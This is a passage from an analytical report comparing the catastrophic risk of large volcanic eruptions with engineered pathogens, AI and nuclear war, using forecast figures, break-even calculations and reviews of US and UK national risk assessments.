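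Access to o3 did not measurably raise the share of people who finished in Hong's trial, so the fivefold increase looks too large for untrained attackers using the AI of that year. It might still be right for newer models or for people with some training. The experts put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but thought it would fall to 0.4 per cent if AI companies blocked attempts to get round their filters and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

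GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models the steps of an attack by one person and finds that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1 per cent. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cause more than 500 times as many deaths as one such epidemic.

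States may pose a different risk from lone attackers. According to a bibliography from the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR, 2026), Robert Kadlec argues that the spread of high-containment laboratories is a security threat. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus reply that better biotechnology does not automatically lead governments to start weapons programmes.

### Where natural pandemics end

Ord lists "naturally" arising pandemics among the human-made risks, and puts the word in quotation marks, because farming, cities and travel affect how diseases emerge and spread. The origin of a particular pandemic can also be unclear. Ord says credible investigations of COVID-19 are divided about evenly between a laboratory escape and a natural source. An escaped virus might be one that scientists had altered or one they had only collected from a bat.

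The tournament counted possible laboratory escapes as fractions. If a panel of experts gave a 30 per cent chance that a pathogen had escaped from a laboratory, the outbreak counted as 0.3 of an escape. This is sensible, but it means that even the historical record of laboratory accidents depends partly on expert judgement. The tournament's questions about mass deaths instead separated genetically engineered pathogens from all others, so a natural virus that escaped from a laboratory freezer would count as "natural".

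Forecasters can start from the historical rate of natural pandemics, but engineered pandemics have no such starting point. The forecasting teams most often put the historical rate of diseases that kill over 1 per cent of humanity within five years at 0.3 to 0.35 per cent a year, which implies a 20 to 24 per cent chance by 2100. Most forecasters gave lower estimates because of vaccines, antibiotics and better health. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's forecasts into yearly rates. Domain experts expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic on this scale to nearly double between the 2020s and the period from 2030 to 2050, and the natural risk to grow by about half.

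A planner can avoid some of this trouble by estimating the risk of all pandemics first and then splitting it by origin. Estimates of AI risk need the same care, because a pathogen designed with AI could count under either pandemics or AI, and adding the two estimates might count it twice.

### A frequency beside a judgement

Rougier and colleagues used geological deposits to estimate the probability of a super-eruption at 0.6 per cent a century. Other researchers can recount those deposits, and new finds should narrow the range around the estimate. A 10 per cent estimate for an AI catastrophe instead summarises what a group of people believe. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) named the lack of real outcomes for calibrating such estimates as a key unsolved problem.

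The 95 per cent interval for the superforecasters' total extinction risk measures how precisely the organisers have estimated the typical superforecaster's opinion. Its top is only twice its bottom, which can make tournament results look as precise as geological ones. But if every participant shared the same mistake, the interval would be even narrower.

Estimates of volcanic risk depend on judgement as well as eruption frequency once they include a death toll. Ord's 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes, for example, depends on how often he thinks a super-eruption would cause an existential catastrophe. The tournament allows a rough check on such judgements. Its superforecasters gave all non-human causes other than disease a 0.05 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. At Rougier's rate, the chance of a super-eruption over the same 78 years is about 0.46 per cent. The forecast therefore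 implies that at most one super-eruption in nine would kill that many people, though the true share could be much higher or lower because nobody has observed one.

Planners can list these numbers side by side if they label each one. A volcanic entry should include the eruption rate, its uncertainty interval, and the separate judgement about deaths. An AI or pathogen entry should include the group that made the forecast, the date, the harm being forecast, and any assumption about how fast technology will advance. For AI, the spread in forecasts between informed groups is more useful than an interval around one group's median.

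## A worked comparison on one scale

To rank eruptions against engineered dangers, a planner can multiply the chance of a large eruption this century by the share of such eruptions that would do a chosen harm, then compare the product with the forecast for an engineered danger doing the same harm. Estimates of the eruption chance from the rock record are 8 per cent for M7 or more (4.7 to 13.7 per cent) and 0.6 per cent for M8 or more (0.2 to 1.9 per cent). The forecasts for engineered dangers come from tournaments and surveys. Nobody has measured the share of eruptions that would do the harm, and Cassidy, in his reply to *Supervolcanoes tail risk has been exaggerated*, doubts that anyone can put a probability on how societies would respond to an eruption. A planner who agrees with him can still calculate how large the share would have to be for the two dangers to be equally likely to do that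 harm.

### The break-even share

Call the chance of the engineered catastrophe E and the chance of the eruption V. The break-even share is

q = E / V

If an engineered catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity has a 3 per cent chance this century, then q is 3 divided by 8, or 37.5 per cent. If the chance is 0.3 per cent, q is about 4 per cent. A planner should rank the engineered danger higher if they think the true share is below q, and the eruption higher if they think it is above q. If q is above 100 per cent, the engineered danger ranks higher however deadly the eruption is.

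The 3 per cent is the median forecast that seven specialists gave for engineered pathogens after the 2022 tournament, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The table uses that figure, the superforecasters' medians, and the AI experts' median from Hadshar.

| Engineered danger | Chance of killing a tenth of humanity | Share of M7-or-larger eruptions that would have to do the same | Share across the eruption interval |
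|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 10% | 6–17% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 27% | 16–45% |
| Pathogens, specialists | 3% | 37.5% | 22–64% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 50% | 29–85% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | impossible | 88% to impossible |

A share of 37.5 per cent is hard to defend for eruptions of M7 or more that kill a tenth of humanity. Super-eruptions make up only about 7 per cent of eruptions of M7 or more, so even if every one of them killed that many people, a third of the eruptions between M7 and M8 would have to do so too. Tambora, an eruption in that range, killed perhaps 0.02 or 0.03 per cent of the people then alive, and would have had to be 300 to 500 times deadlier to kill a tenth of them.

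Changbaishan in 946, Rinjani in 1257 and Tambora in 1815 all reached M7, and none is known to have killed close to a tenth of humanity. This record is not decisive, because if 37.5 per cent of M7 eruptions caused a global catastrophe, three in a row would still pass without one about a quarter of the time. The case against a high share rests on how far Tambora's death toll fell below a tenth of humanity.

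The share of eruptions of M7 or more that kill a tenth of humanity would reach 4 per cent if just over half of super-eruptions did so, even if no smaller eruption did. Superforecasters would probably still put the share lower. They gave all non-human causes apart from disease a 0.05 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, which implies that fewer than one in 100 eruptions of M7 or more would do so.

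The forecasts cover the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, while the eruption figure covers 100 years. The chance of an eruption of M7 or more in 78 years is 6.3 per cent, not 8, which raises the 37.5 per cent to 48 per cent. The mismatch therefore overstates eruption risk relative to the forecasts by about a quarter, so it cannot explain why eruptions come out lower.

Lowering the threshold from a tenth of humanity killed to 1 per cent raises the probability for pandemics as well as for eruptions. Williams reports that superforecasters gave an engineered pathogen a 4 per cent chance of killing more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years, and specialists gave it 10.25 per cent. For volcanoes to match the superforecasters' figure, half of all eruptions of M7 or more would have to kill over 82 million people. Even if every such eruption killed that many, the probability would still be lower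 than the specialists' figure.

### Extinction

M8 is the sensible starting point for extinction, since our species has already survived about 170 eruptions of M7 or more. We can work back from Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes, 1 in 10,000 this century, in the same way. Dividing that 0.01 per cent by the 0.6 per cent chance of an M8 eruption gives 1.7 per cent, so about one super-eruption in 60 would have to end in existential catastrophe. Across the interval for M8, the implied share runs from 0.5 to 5 per cent. Ord's figure includes collapse without recovery, so the share that killed everyone would be smaller.

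Whether 1.7 per cent is plausible depends on which super-eruptions could cause an existential catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* notes that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause extinction, and quotes a return period of 60,000 to 6 million years for eruptions as large as Toba. If only eruptions of that size counted, and they happened every 60,000 years, 6 per cent of them would have to end in existential catastrophe to match Ord's figure. If they happened every 6 million years, his figure would be impossible, because the chance of such an eruption in a century would itself be below 1 in 10,000.

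The superforecasters' figure for extinction from engineered pathogens is also 0.01 per cent, so super-eruptions would match it if 1.7 per cent of them left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The share would have to be 12 per cent to match nuclear weapons (0.074 per cent) and 63 per cent to match AI (0.38 per cent). A share above one in five is unlikely, because our ancestors survived about a dozen super-eruptions. The specialists' figures, 1 per cent for engineered pathogens and 3 per cent for AI, are higher than the chance of a super-eruption.

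### Expected deaths

Suppose that eruptions of M7 or more would kill 1 per cent of humanity on average. With 8.2 billion people alive,

0.08 × 0.01 × 8.2 billion ≈ 6.6 million

expected deaths a century, or about 66,000 a year. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and a fairly pessimistic one, since it is more than 30 times Tambora's share.

An online essay, *Volcanic winters have happened before*, gives a higher figure. It estimates the chance of cooling by at least 1 °C over land at about 1 in 500 a year, and the average death toll at about 200,000 a year, or 20 million a century. Dividing the annual deaths by the annual chance gives about 100 million deaths per event, or 1.2 per cent of humanity. The simple calculation gives nearly the same severity, but the essay estimates that cooling of this size happens 2.4 times as often as Rougier's M7 eruptions. The essay describes its model as crude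 and cautions that the total would fall a great deal if the world could prevent famine when land cools by 1 to 4 °C, the range that accounts for most of the expected deaths.

Gulf News' *A giant volcano could end human life on Earth* estimates that super-eruptions alone would kill about 17,000 people a year on average if one occurred every 45,000 years. That implies about 765 million deaths per eruption. If one occurred every 17,000 years, as Rougier and colleagues estimated, the same toll would average 45,000 deaths a year, or 4.5 million a century.

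Turning the engineered forecasts into deaths takes one more step, because "at least a tenth" covers everything from 820 million deaths to all 8.2 billion. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* deals with this for engineered pandemics by using two forecasts from the tournament, one for a tenth killed and one for extinction. A simple version counts extinction at 8.2 billion deaths and every other catastrophe at the minimum of 820 million. For AI, using the superforecasters' medians, that is

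(2.13% − 0.38%) × 820 million + 0.38% × 8.2 billion ≈ 46 million.

More than two-thirds of the total comes from the extinction term, although extinction accounts for less than a fifth of the probability. The same calculation gives about 7 million for engineered pathogens and 38 million for nuclear weapons.

These estimates are low because they leave out disasters that kill fewer than a tenth of humanity, and most catastrophes above that threshold would kill more than the minimum. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate of over 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion from one between Russia and the United States, though another group predicts less smoke and milder effects. If a typical nuclear catastrophe killed 2 billion people, a 4 per cent chance would mean 80 million expected deaths.

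### Low, central and high cases

Each entry needs a range to show how much the answer could change. For the engineered dangers, the central case is the superforecasters' median and the high case is the specialists' median. This comparison has no specialist figure for a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so its high case is assumed to be double the central figure. The low case is also an assumption, set at one-tenth of the central figure, which is about as much uncertainty as Ord allows in his own estimates.

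The eruption rows use the low, central and high ends of Rougier's intervals with these assumptions:

- Of eruptions between M7 and M8, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent kill a tenth of humanity.
- Of super-eruptions, 2, 20 or 100 per cent do.
- One super-eruption in 10,000 (low) or in 1,000 (central) causes extinction. The high case is the limit of one in 870 a century that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer from our survival, as if eruptions made up all natural risk.
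- Eruptions of M7 or more kill 0.03, 1 or 5 per cent of humanity on average.

| Harm this century | Danger | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity killed | Eruptions | 0.009% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| | Engineered pathogens | 0.08% | 0.8% | 3% |
| | AI | 0.2% | 2.1% | 12% |
| | Nuclear weapons | 0.4% | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction | Eruptions | 0.00002% | 0.0006% | 0.11% |
| | Engineered pathogens | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% |
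| | AI | 0.04% | 0.38% | 3% |
| | Nuclear weapons | 0.007% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Expected deaths | Eruptions | 0.1 million | 6.6 million | 56 million |
| | Engineered pathogens | 0.7 million | 7 million | 98 million |
| | AI | 5 million | 46 million | 320 million |
| | Nuclear weapons | 4 million | 38 million | 106 million |

No ranking holds if eruptions are set at their high estimate and the risk they are compared with at its low estimate. This test is severe because each extreme eruption estimate already combines several unlikely inputs. A fairer test varies one risk at a time and keeps the other at its central estimate.

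Two rankings hold. Nuclear weapons still rank above eruptions as a cause of global catastrophe, though only by a factor of two at the lowest nuclear figure. AI still ranks above eruptions as a cause of extinction, and by a wide margin unless the eruption risk is as high as the survival record allows. The central extinction figure for eruptions is below the low figure for every engineered danger in the table, though the gap for pathogens is too small to be reliable.

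AI narrowly fails to rank above eruptions as a risk of global catastrophe when its central estimate, 2.1 per cent, is compared with the high estimate for eruptions, 3.1 per cent. But the high estimate assumes that one in ten eruptions between M7 and M8 would kill 800 million people, that every super-eruption would, and that both happen at the highest rates consistent with the rock record. The AI estimate also dates from 2022, and the forecasters who made it underestimated AI progress.

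Of the engineered risks, pathogens are the closest to eruptions. On the central estimates, they are four times as likely as eruptions to cause a global catastrophe, but changing either estimate reverses the order. The two are almost equal on expected deaths, and no engineered risk stays above eruptions on that measure under the one-at-a-time test. Eruptions look most serious relative to engineered risks on this measure because it counts famines that kill tens of millions, which the other two measures leave out. It also depends most directly on a guess about how many people an average eruption would kill.

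### Which inputs move the answer

Varying one input at a time shows where better evidence would help. The central estimate of the chance that an eruption kills a tenth of humanity is 0.2 per cent, with about 0.07 percentage points from eruptions between M7 and M8 and 0.12 from super-eruptions.

| Input | Range tried | Resulting chance that an eruption kills a tenth of humanity | High result divided by low |
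|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an eruption between M7 and M8 | 4.5–12% | 0.16–0.24% | 1.5 |
| Chance of a super-eruption | 0.2–1.9% | 0.12–0.46% | 4 |
| Share of M7 to M8 eruptions that kill a tenth | 0.1–10% | 0.12–0.86% | 7 |
| Share of super-eruptions that kill a tenth | 2–100% | 0.09–0.66% | 8 |

More field geology on M7 eruptions would barely change the ranking. A narrower estimate of how often super-eruptions occur would help more, and it would help most to learn how an eruption affects food supplies and whether governments keep trading grain after one.

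Severity also may not keep rising with size, since Enger and colleagues found that cooling levels off in the largest eruptions. If M8 eruptions were only a little worse than M7 ones, the 20 per cent share for super-eruptions would be too high, and most of the risk would come from smaller, more common eruptions.

The frequency matters more if a planner uses the ice record instead of the rock record. Mani's "one-in-six chance", quoted by the University of Birmingham, would lower the break-even share for a 3 per cent danger from 37.5 to 18 per cent. But the planner would then need a new estimate of the share, because the ice records sulfur and not mass.

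Among the engineered risks, the estimates vary most with the choice of forecasters. Hadshar reports that the AI experts who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave AI a 3 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity, against 12 per cent for AI experts as a whole. The first group had only five members, but switching between the groups changes the AI entry fourfold, as much as the super-eruption entry changes across its whole interval.

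### Errors that tilt the comparison

The 8 per cent chance of an eruption of M7 or more already includes M8, so adding the 0.6 per cent chance of a super-eruption counts super-eruptions twice. The error is small for the probabilities, because 8.6 is close to 8, but larger for expected deaths. Adding the 4.5 million expected deaths from super-eruptions to the 6.6 million from all eruptions of M7 or more gives 11.1 million, which is about two-thirds too high. The table treats the sizes separately by subtracting the M8 rate from the M7 rate, which leaves a 7.5 per cent chance of an eruption between M7 and M8.

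Multiplying best guesses usually understates a risk, especially when the inputs are very uncertain. If an input could be ten times higher or ten times lower, its average is well above its middle value, because the high cases raise the average more than the low cases reduce it. If the three cases in the table had equal weight, the average chance that an eruption kills a tenth of humanity would be 1.1 per cent, over five times the central figure. The average for engineered pathogens would be 1.3 per cent, less than double its central figure, so the fourfold gap between the two risks would almost close. Equal weighting overweights the high eruption case, which needs everything to go wrong at once. However, any weight on that case raises the average, which is the right number to use for expected deaths.

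The forecasts have the same problem, since each is the median of a group whose members disagree widely. The group's figure depends on the choice of summary statistic and on the treatment of people who answered zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an online analysis of the tournament, leaves out the zeros, which raises its typical figures.

A war caused by an eruption can be counted in two rows. The superforecasters' 4 per cent covers nuclear catastrophes whatever their cause, so it already includes a war over food after a failed harvest. Suppose one in 200 eruptions of M7 or more led to a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity. The chance of such a war this century would be 0.04 per cent, which would raise the eruption row by a fifth but is only a hundredth of the nuclear row. A total for all dangers should count the war only once. A planner deciding only what volcano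 preparation is worth can fairly include it in the eruption row, because food aid after the eruption might have prevented the war.

Comparing a yearly figure for one danger with a century figure for another can make the second look up to 100 times larger than it should. The volcanic winter essay estimates 200,000 deaths a year, while the simple calculation gives 6.6 million a century. Over a century, the essay's estimate comes to 20 million, about three times the other. Biological forecasts can be mixed up in the same way, because surveys of epidemic risk often use a yearly chance while the tournament's forecasts ran to 2100. Multiplying a small yearly chance by 100 gives roughly the chance over a century, but 1.5 per cent a year would become 150 per cent, when the correct figure is 78 per cent.

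## How official risk assessments rank rare eruptions

The United States and the United Kingdom have both published risk assessments that list volcanoes alongside human-made dangers. The American assessment covers 30 years and, among eruptions, gives a likelihood only for super-eruptions. The British assessment covers five years, and its main volcanic scenario is an ash cloud that grounds flights. Neither assessment shows whether a large eruption matters more than an engineered pandemic.

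### The American assessment

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. The original bill, according to *Senate Report 117-254*, would have set up a committee of government agencies. The final Act instead gives the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), who must coordinate with officials across the government, including the director of the US Geological Survey.

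The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* do not specify a death toll. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An existential risk is the potential for human extinction, so a collapse without recovery, which Ord counts as existential, would be only a global catastrophe under these definitions. The definition of "threats" is looser and includes anything that could cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, which in American law means systems vital to the United States. An eruption that wrecked the American power grid might therefore qualify as a threat even if other countries suffered little damage.

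The Department of Homeland Security asked a research centre run by RAND, a policy institute, to carry out the first assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed published research on the six dangers that Congress had named.

| Danger | Likelihood | Worst consequences | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | A VEI 8 eruption about every 15,000 years | Environmental damage, leading to social instability and deaths | Clear that they happen; limited on timing and global effects |
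| Asteroids and comets | A 3-kilometre object about every 10 million years | Possible human extinction | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Billions of deaths, possible extinction | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4 °C | Deaths and damage to ecosystems | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
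| Severe pandemics | No figure | Deaths, illness and massive disruption | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Worsens other risks; people might lose control of their future | Little data or rigorous modelling |

The likelihood column cannot rank the hazards because its entries measure different things. The volcano and asteroid entries are frequencies of events, the nuclear entry is a range of estimates from other sources, and the climate entry is the chance of passing a given temperature. None is the chance of a stated harm. Planners can still compare volcanoes with asteroids, since a VEI 8 eruption is nearly 700 times as frequent as the impact of a 3-kilometre asteroid. The column gives no number for pandemics or AI.

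RAND's team chose this approach deliberately, and its report has a section titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Instead of a ranking, the report has a chart that plots the geographic reach of each danger against the quality of the evidence. The chart separates an eruption's local effects from its effects on the world's atmosphere, and natural pandemics from intentional ones. Readers who want a ranking have to make their own. A commentary published by the American Enterprise Institute includes a table of what to fear most, labeled "my reading" of the assessment.

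Leaving out a probability is easy to defend for AI, because informed groups disagree so widely about it, but harder to defend for volcanoes. RAND's frequency implies a 0.7 per cent chance of a super-eruption per century, close to Rougier's 0.6 per cent, and the team could have worked out a break-even share against a given chance of nuclear war.

The assessment also focuses too narrowly on the largest eruptions for a planner worried about famine. Congress wrote "supervolcanoes" into the Act, and the summary gives a likelihood only for VEI 8 eruptions. Over the 30 years the Act covers, an eruption of M7 or more is about 12 times as likely as one of VEI 8. In the central case of the worked comparison, eruptions between M7 and M8 account for more than a third of the chance that an eruption kills a tenth of humanity.

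Willis and colleagues expect the risk from volcanoes and asteroids to stay level or fall over the next decade and the other four risks to rise, though they are unsure how much AI risk will change. They recommend planning for a hazard once its assessment rests on adequate evidence. That would favour hazards with a geological record over engineered pandemics, but they also call for planning that can cope with uncertainty that can't be resolved.

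Congress intended the assessment to lead to action, so the Act also requires a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe, to supplement the government's existing emergency plans, and a national exercise to test it. According to PolicyRisk, a commentary site, the Act also requires a stronger annex on catastrophic incidents. It is unclear whether FEMA had finished any of this by the end of 2026. The first report to Congress was due in December 2023, and the Act requires another every ten years, so the next is due in 2033. That interval suits volcanoes but is far too slow for AI. RAND's assessment already predates the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and the 2026 forecasts.

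### The British register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment and is for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Government departments describe each risk as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event once they have excluded highly unlikely ones. They then estimate the chance that this scenario happens at least once in the next five years, or in the next two years for deliberate attacks, because attackers' intentions and abilities can change quickly. The chance falls into one of five bands:

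| Score | Chance within the window |
|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | over 25% |

The impact score also runs from 1 to 5 and combines seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the top band starts just above 1,000 for deaths and at tens of billions of pounds for economic cost. These thresholds are sensible for floods and power cuts, but a disaster that killed 2,000 people in Britain would get the same score for deaths as one that killed 7 million, about a tenth of the population.

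The volcanic scenario in the 2025 edition is an eruption that sends ash into British airspace. Flights suffer severe disruption for up to 15 days and moderate disruption for another 10, spread over three months. The scenario assumes no particular volcano. The entry mentions Santorini and Vesuvius but identifies Iceland as the greatest risk. So does the UK government's *Volcanic eruptions*, a summary for the transport sector. The scenario is in effect a longer version of the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull. It scores 3 ("moderate") for impact and 4 for likelihood, and its position is the same in the 2026 grid. The 2026 guide does not list volcanoes among the most significant risks.

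Much larger eruptions appear only as a variation on this scenario. The entry describes an eruption of VEI 7 or more that spreads ash and gas across the northern hemisphere, with "widespread devastation", a humanitarian crisis abroad, broken supply chains and hazardous weather. The Cabinet Office's *Volcanic eruption*, a web page for the 2023 edition, already included this variation. The variation has no score of its own, and the text does not mention failed harvests, the most likely way for such an eruption to kill people far away.

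The 2025 edition added a gas-rich eruption as a less likely and less serious variation, noting that the risk to aircraft would probably be limited. That assessment may be right for a modest Icelandic eruption, but volcanic gas affects the climate more than ash does.

Engineered dangers are spread across several entries. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen of any origin has the top impact score and a 5 to 25 per cent chance within five years. The largest chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks also have the top impact score, with a chance of under 1 per cent in two years. The accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory scored 2 for impact in 2025, with a chance below 0.2 per cent, presumably because in the scenario responders contain the outbreak. An engineered pandemic could fall under any of these three entries. Nuclear miscalculation between other countries scores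 4 for impact, one step below a pandemic.

The register has no entry for AI as a cause of catastrophe. The government treats AI as a "chronic" risk, one that gradually erodes security or prosperity, and assesses it in a separate process along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. For the register, officials consider how AI could worsen the listed emergencies, for instance by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. A sudden loss of control over an AI system, the event behind most of the high forecasts, would be an acute emergency, but the register's published risks do not include it.

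### How the time window and national frame lower an eruption's rank

The chance of an eruption looks very different over 5, 30 and 100 years. These figures use Rougier's return periods:

| Window | Where planners use it | M7 or more | M8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | UK register, accidents and natural hazards | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 30 years | US Act | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 100 years | Ord's estimates | 8% | 0.6% |

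A shorter window reduces the chance of every steady, rare danger by about the same factor, so it cannot on its own move eruptions below nuclear war. The window's length matters when officials leave out anything below a certain probability. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, described the register in Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025) as covering acute risks "likely to occur over the next two-five years", and a minister gave the same horizon in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). An M7 eruption is unlikely within five years, but so are many risks on the register. A 0.4 per cent chance would put it in the second band, alongside severe drought and one band above several other entries.

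An M7 eruption is missing from the assessment mainly because it would fall under the same entry as the ash cloud. The ash cloud is between 12 and 60 times as likely as an M7 eruption anywhere in the world, so officials choosing the worst plausible eruption can discard M7 as too improbable. If worldwide harvest failure were a separate risk, they would compare an M7 eruption with other causes of food shortage, and might count it as a reasonable worst case.

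The grid rates malicious risks over two years and natural ones over five, so a malicious danger can look rarer than an equally frequent natural one. The experts' estimate of 0.3 per cent a year for a large human-caused epidemic, for example, comes to 0.6 per cent over two years, which falls in the second band, and 1.5 per cent over five, which falls in the third.

The focus on Britain affects the rankings more than the time window does. Officials mainly score a disaster's impact on Britain, even when it happens elsewhere. The 2025 register gives a score of only "moderate" to a scenario in which an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in the Bay of Bengal causes a tsunami that strikes Myanmar, Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka. Deaths abroad count mostly through their consequences for Britain, such as refugees, aid or damage to foreign relations. The deaths near Tambora would therefore add little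 to the score.

An M7 eruption might still score highly for its effects within Britain. Britain produces about 3 per cent of world output, and 3 per cent of Lloyd's $1.6 trillion average loss would be nearly $50 billion, enough for the top band of economic cost. An Indonesian eruption might cost Britain less than the American one that Lloyd's modelled.

The register does include disasters that nobody alive has seen. According to Parallel Parliament's *Solar Events* (2025), the government added severe space weather in 2012, drawing on lessons from the Icelandic eruptions of 2010. The scenario is a storm like the Carrington Event of 1859, which happened only 44 years after Tambora erupted. But such a storm is more likely than an M7 eruption and would hit the British grid directly. Recent events also prompt many of the changes. The 2026 edition added a digital failure after the worldwide IT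 outage of 2024, and a cyber attack on water supplies after reports of real attacks. No eruption since 1815 has given officials a similar reason to add a harvest failure.

UNDRR's international review, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), produced a different list, made up of hazards that could grow into global or existential catastrophes. Its only geological entry is volcanic gases and aerosols, which appear beside deadly pandemics and nuclear winter. Because the review was not scoring one country's losses, it selected the part of an eruption that can affect every continent.

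### Should national registers include the largest eruptions?

*Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, Florian Ulrich Jehn's September 2026 opinion article for Live Science, calls on governments to include nuclear war, a huge eruption and a continent-wide blackout in their national risk assessments. It also proposes emergency trade rules and pilot projects for new foods. In its opening scenario, an eruption in Southeast Asia causes harvests to fail from the American Midwest to the Asian monsoon belt, and countries close their borders. These harvest losses are more severe than those in simulations of a Tambora-sized eruption, where North American harvests rise slightly. The border closures are more plausible, because governments quickly banned food exports in 2008 and 2022.

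Jehn's proposal would change less in Britain than it might seem, because the register already mentions a VEI 7 eruption, a nuclear exchange between other countries and a national power cut. The eruption has no score, but the register's rules would allow one. Officials can add a second scenario to a risk if that scenario has substantially different impacts or needs significantly different planning, as they do for coastal, river and surface-water flooding. An eruption that caused famine abroad would differ in both ways from one that cancelled flights for a fortnight.

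There is still a good case for leaving very rare events out. The register is a working document for people such as the members of England's 38 local resilience forums, who coordinate the emergency services, councils and health providers in each area. They can do a great deal about a flood but very little about a failed monsoon. Including a VEI 7 eruption would give some reason to include a medium-sized asteroid too, and a long list of remote disasters could distract from the likely ones. The scores would also be close to guesswork, since an M7 eruption might cause anything from a brief rise in food prices to the worst shortage in Britain's modern history.

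The government's strongest argument is that it prepares for the consequences of emergencies, so the same stockpiles and response teams should work whatever the cause, and the register needs to list only a representative sample of risks. But this approach covers a consequence only if at least one listed risk would produce it. The 2025 register includes a disruption to the world's oil trade but not a worldwide grain shortage, and the additions described in the 2026 guide do not include one either. Adding a food-import shock would close the gap without asking local planners to think about volcanoes. It would also cover a nuclear winter or droughts on several continents at once.

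Rare events could also have their own assessment, as they do under the American Act. Britain assesses chronic risks separately, but an eruption is too sudden to count as chronic, and an M7 eruption is too improbable to be the register's main volcanic scenario, so neither process examines M7 eruptions properly. An assessment with a 30-year or 100-year window could do so if it used one definition of harm for every danger and included eruptions of M7 and above. Someone would also have to be responsible for acting on it. Each British department is responsible for particular risks, and a volcanic scenario about grounded flights gives the department in charge of food little reason to plan for an eruption.

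## Deciding how much effort to give each risk

A department that took charge of planning for a volcanic famine would still have to decide how much to spend, and a ranking of dangers by size cannot settle that. A planner wants to know where the next dollar would avert the most harm:

harm averted per dollar = expected harm × share of that harm a measure removes ÷ cost of the measure

A ranking gives only the expected harm from each risk, but the best use of money also depends on how much of that harm it would prevent. In the worked comparison's central estimates, AI causes about 46 million expected deaths this century and eruptions of M7 or more cause about 6.6 million. Suppose a billion dollars would prevent 1 per cent of the AI deaths but 10 per cent of the eruption deaths, because nobody has yet taken the easy steps against eruptions. The billion would avert 460,000 deaths if spent on AI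 and 660,000 if spent on eruptions, although AI is expected to cause about seven times as many deaths. But if a second billion spent on eruptions prevented only 1 per cent of the remaining deaths, it would avert about 59,000, and would be better spent on AI.

### Measures against eruptions

Volcanologists cannot monitor a volcano they do not know is dangerous. According to the University of Cambridge release, they can locate only a handful of the 97 largest eruptions of the past 60,000 years. Mani and colleagues cite an estimate that the geological record lacks more than 80 per cent of the eruptions capable of affecting the climate. Cores from lakes and the sea floor, especially around Southeast Asia, would reveal some of the missing ones. This work is cheap by government standards. The US Department of the Interior (2026) proposes to cut American volcanic hazard assessments by $6 million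 in 2027, a large share of the $37.5 million volcano programme. A list of the volcanoes that have produced M7 eruptions would show where to put instruments, though better estimates of how often such eruptions happen would barely change the ranking.

Rising magma causes small earthquakes, makes the ground swell and releases gas, all of which instruments can detect. Only 27 per cent of eruptions had a seismometer nearby, and only a third of the data from those eruptions has reached the global database of volcanic unrest, so volcanologists can compare the warning signs from fewer than one eruption in ten. More instruments would help, but some volcanoes erupt with almost no warning, others show unrest for years without erupting, and the signs may not indicate how large an eruption will be.

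Satellites can watch remote volcanoes that have no instruments on the ground. Mani says in the Cambridge release that volcanologists have been asking for a dedicated satellite for more than twenty years and sometimes rely on the generosity of private companies for urgent images. It would be cheaper to extend the existing International Charter on Space and Major Disasters to cover emerging threats before a disaster strikes, as Brocklebank, Plag and colleagues (2015) recommend in *Extreme Geohazards*, a paper for the European Science Foundation.

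American policy may be moving the other way. Dreier (2026), in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, counts 16 Earth-science missions that the White House request would probably end, including Aura, which studies the ozone layer and can also measure volcanic sulfur dioxide, and a planned mission to observe aerosols. After a large eruption, scientists would need such measurements quickly to estimate the cooling. Aura cost $8.3 million in 2026. Congress rejected similar cuts in January 2026.

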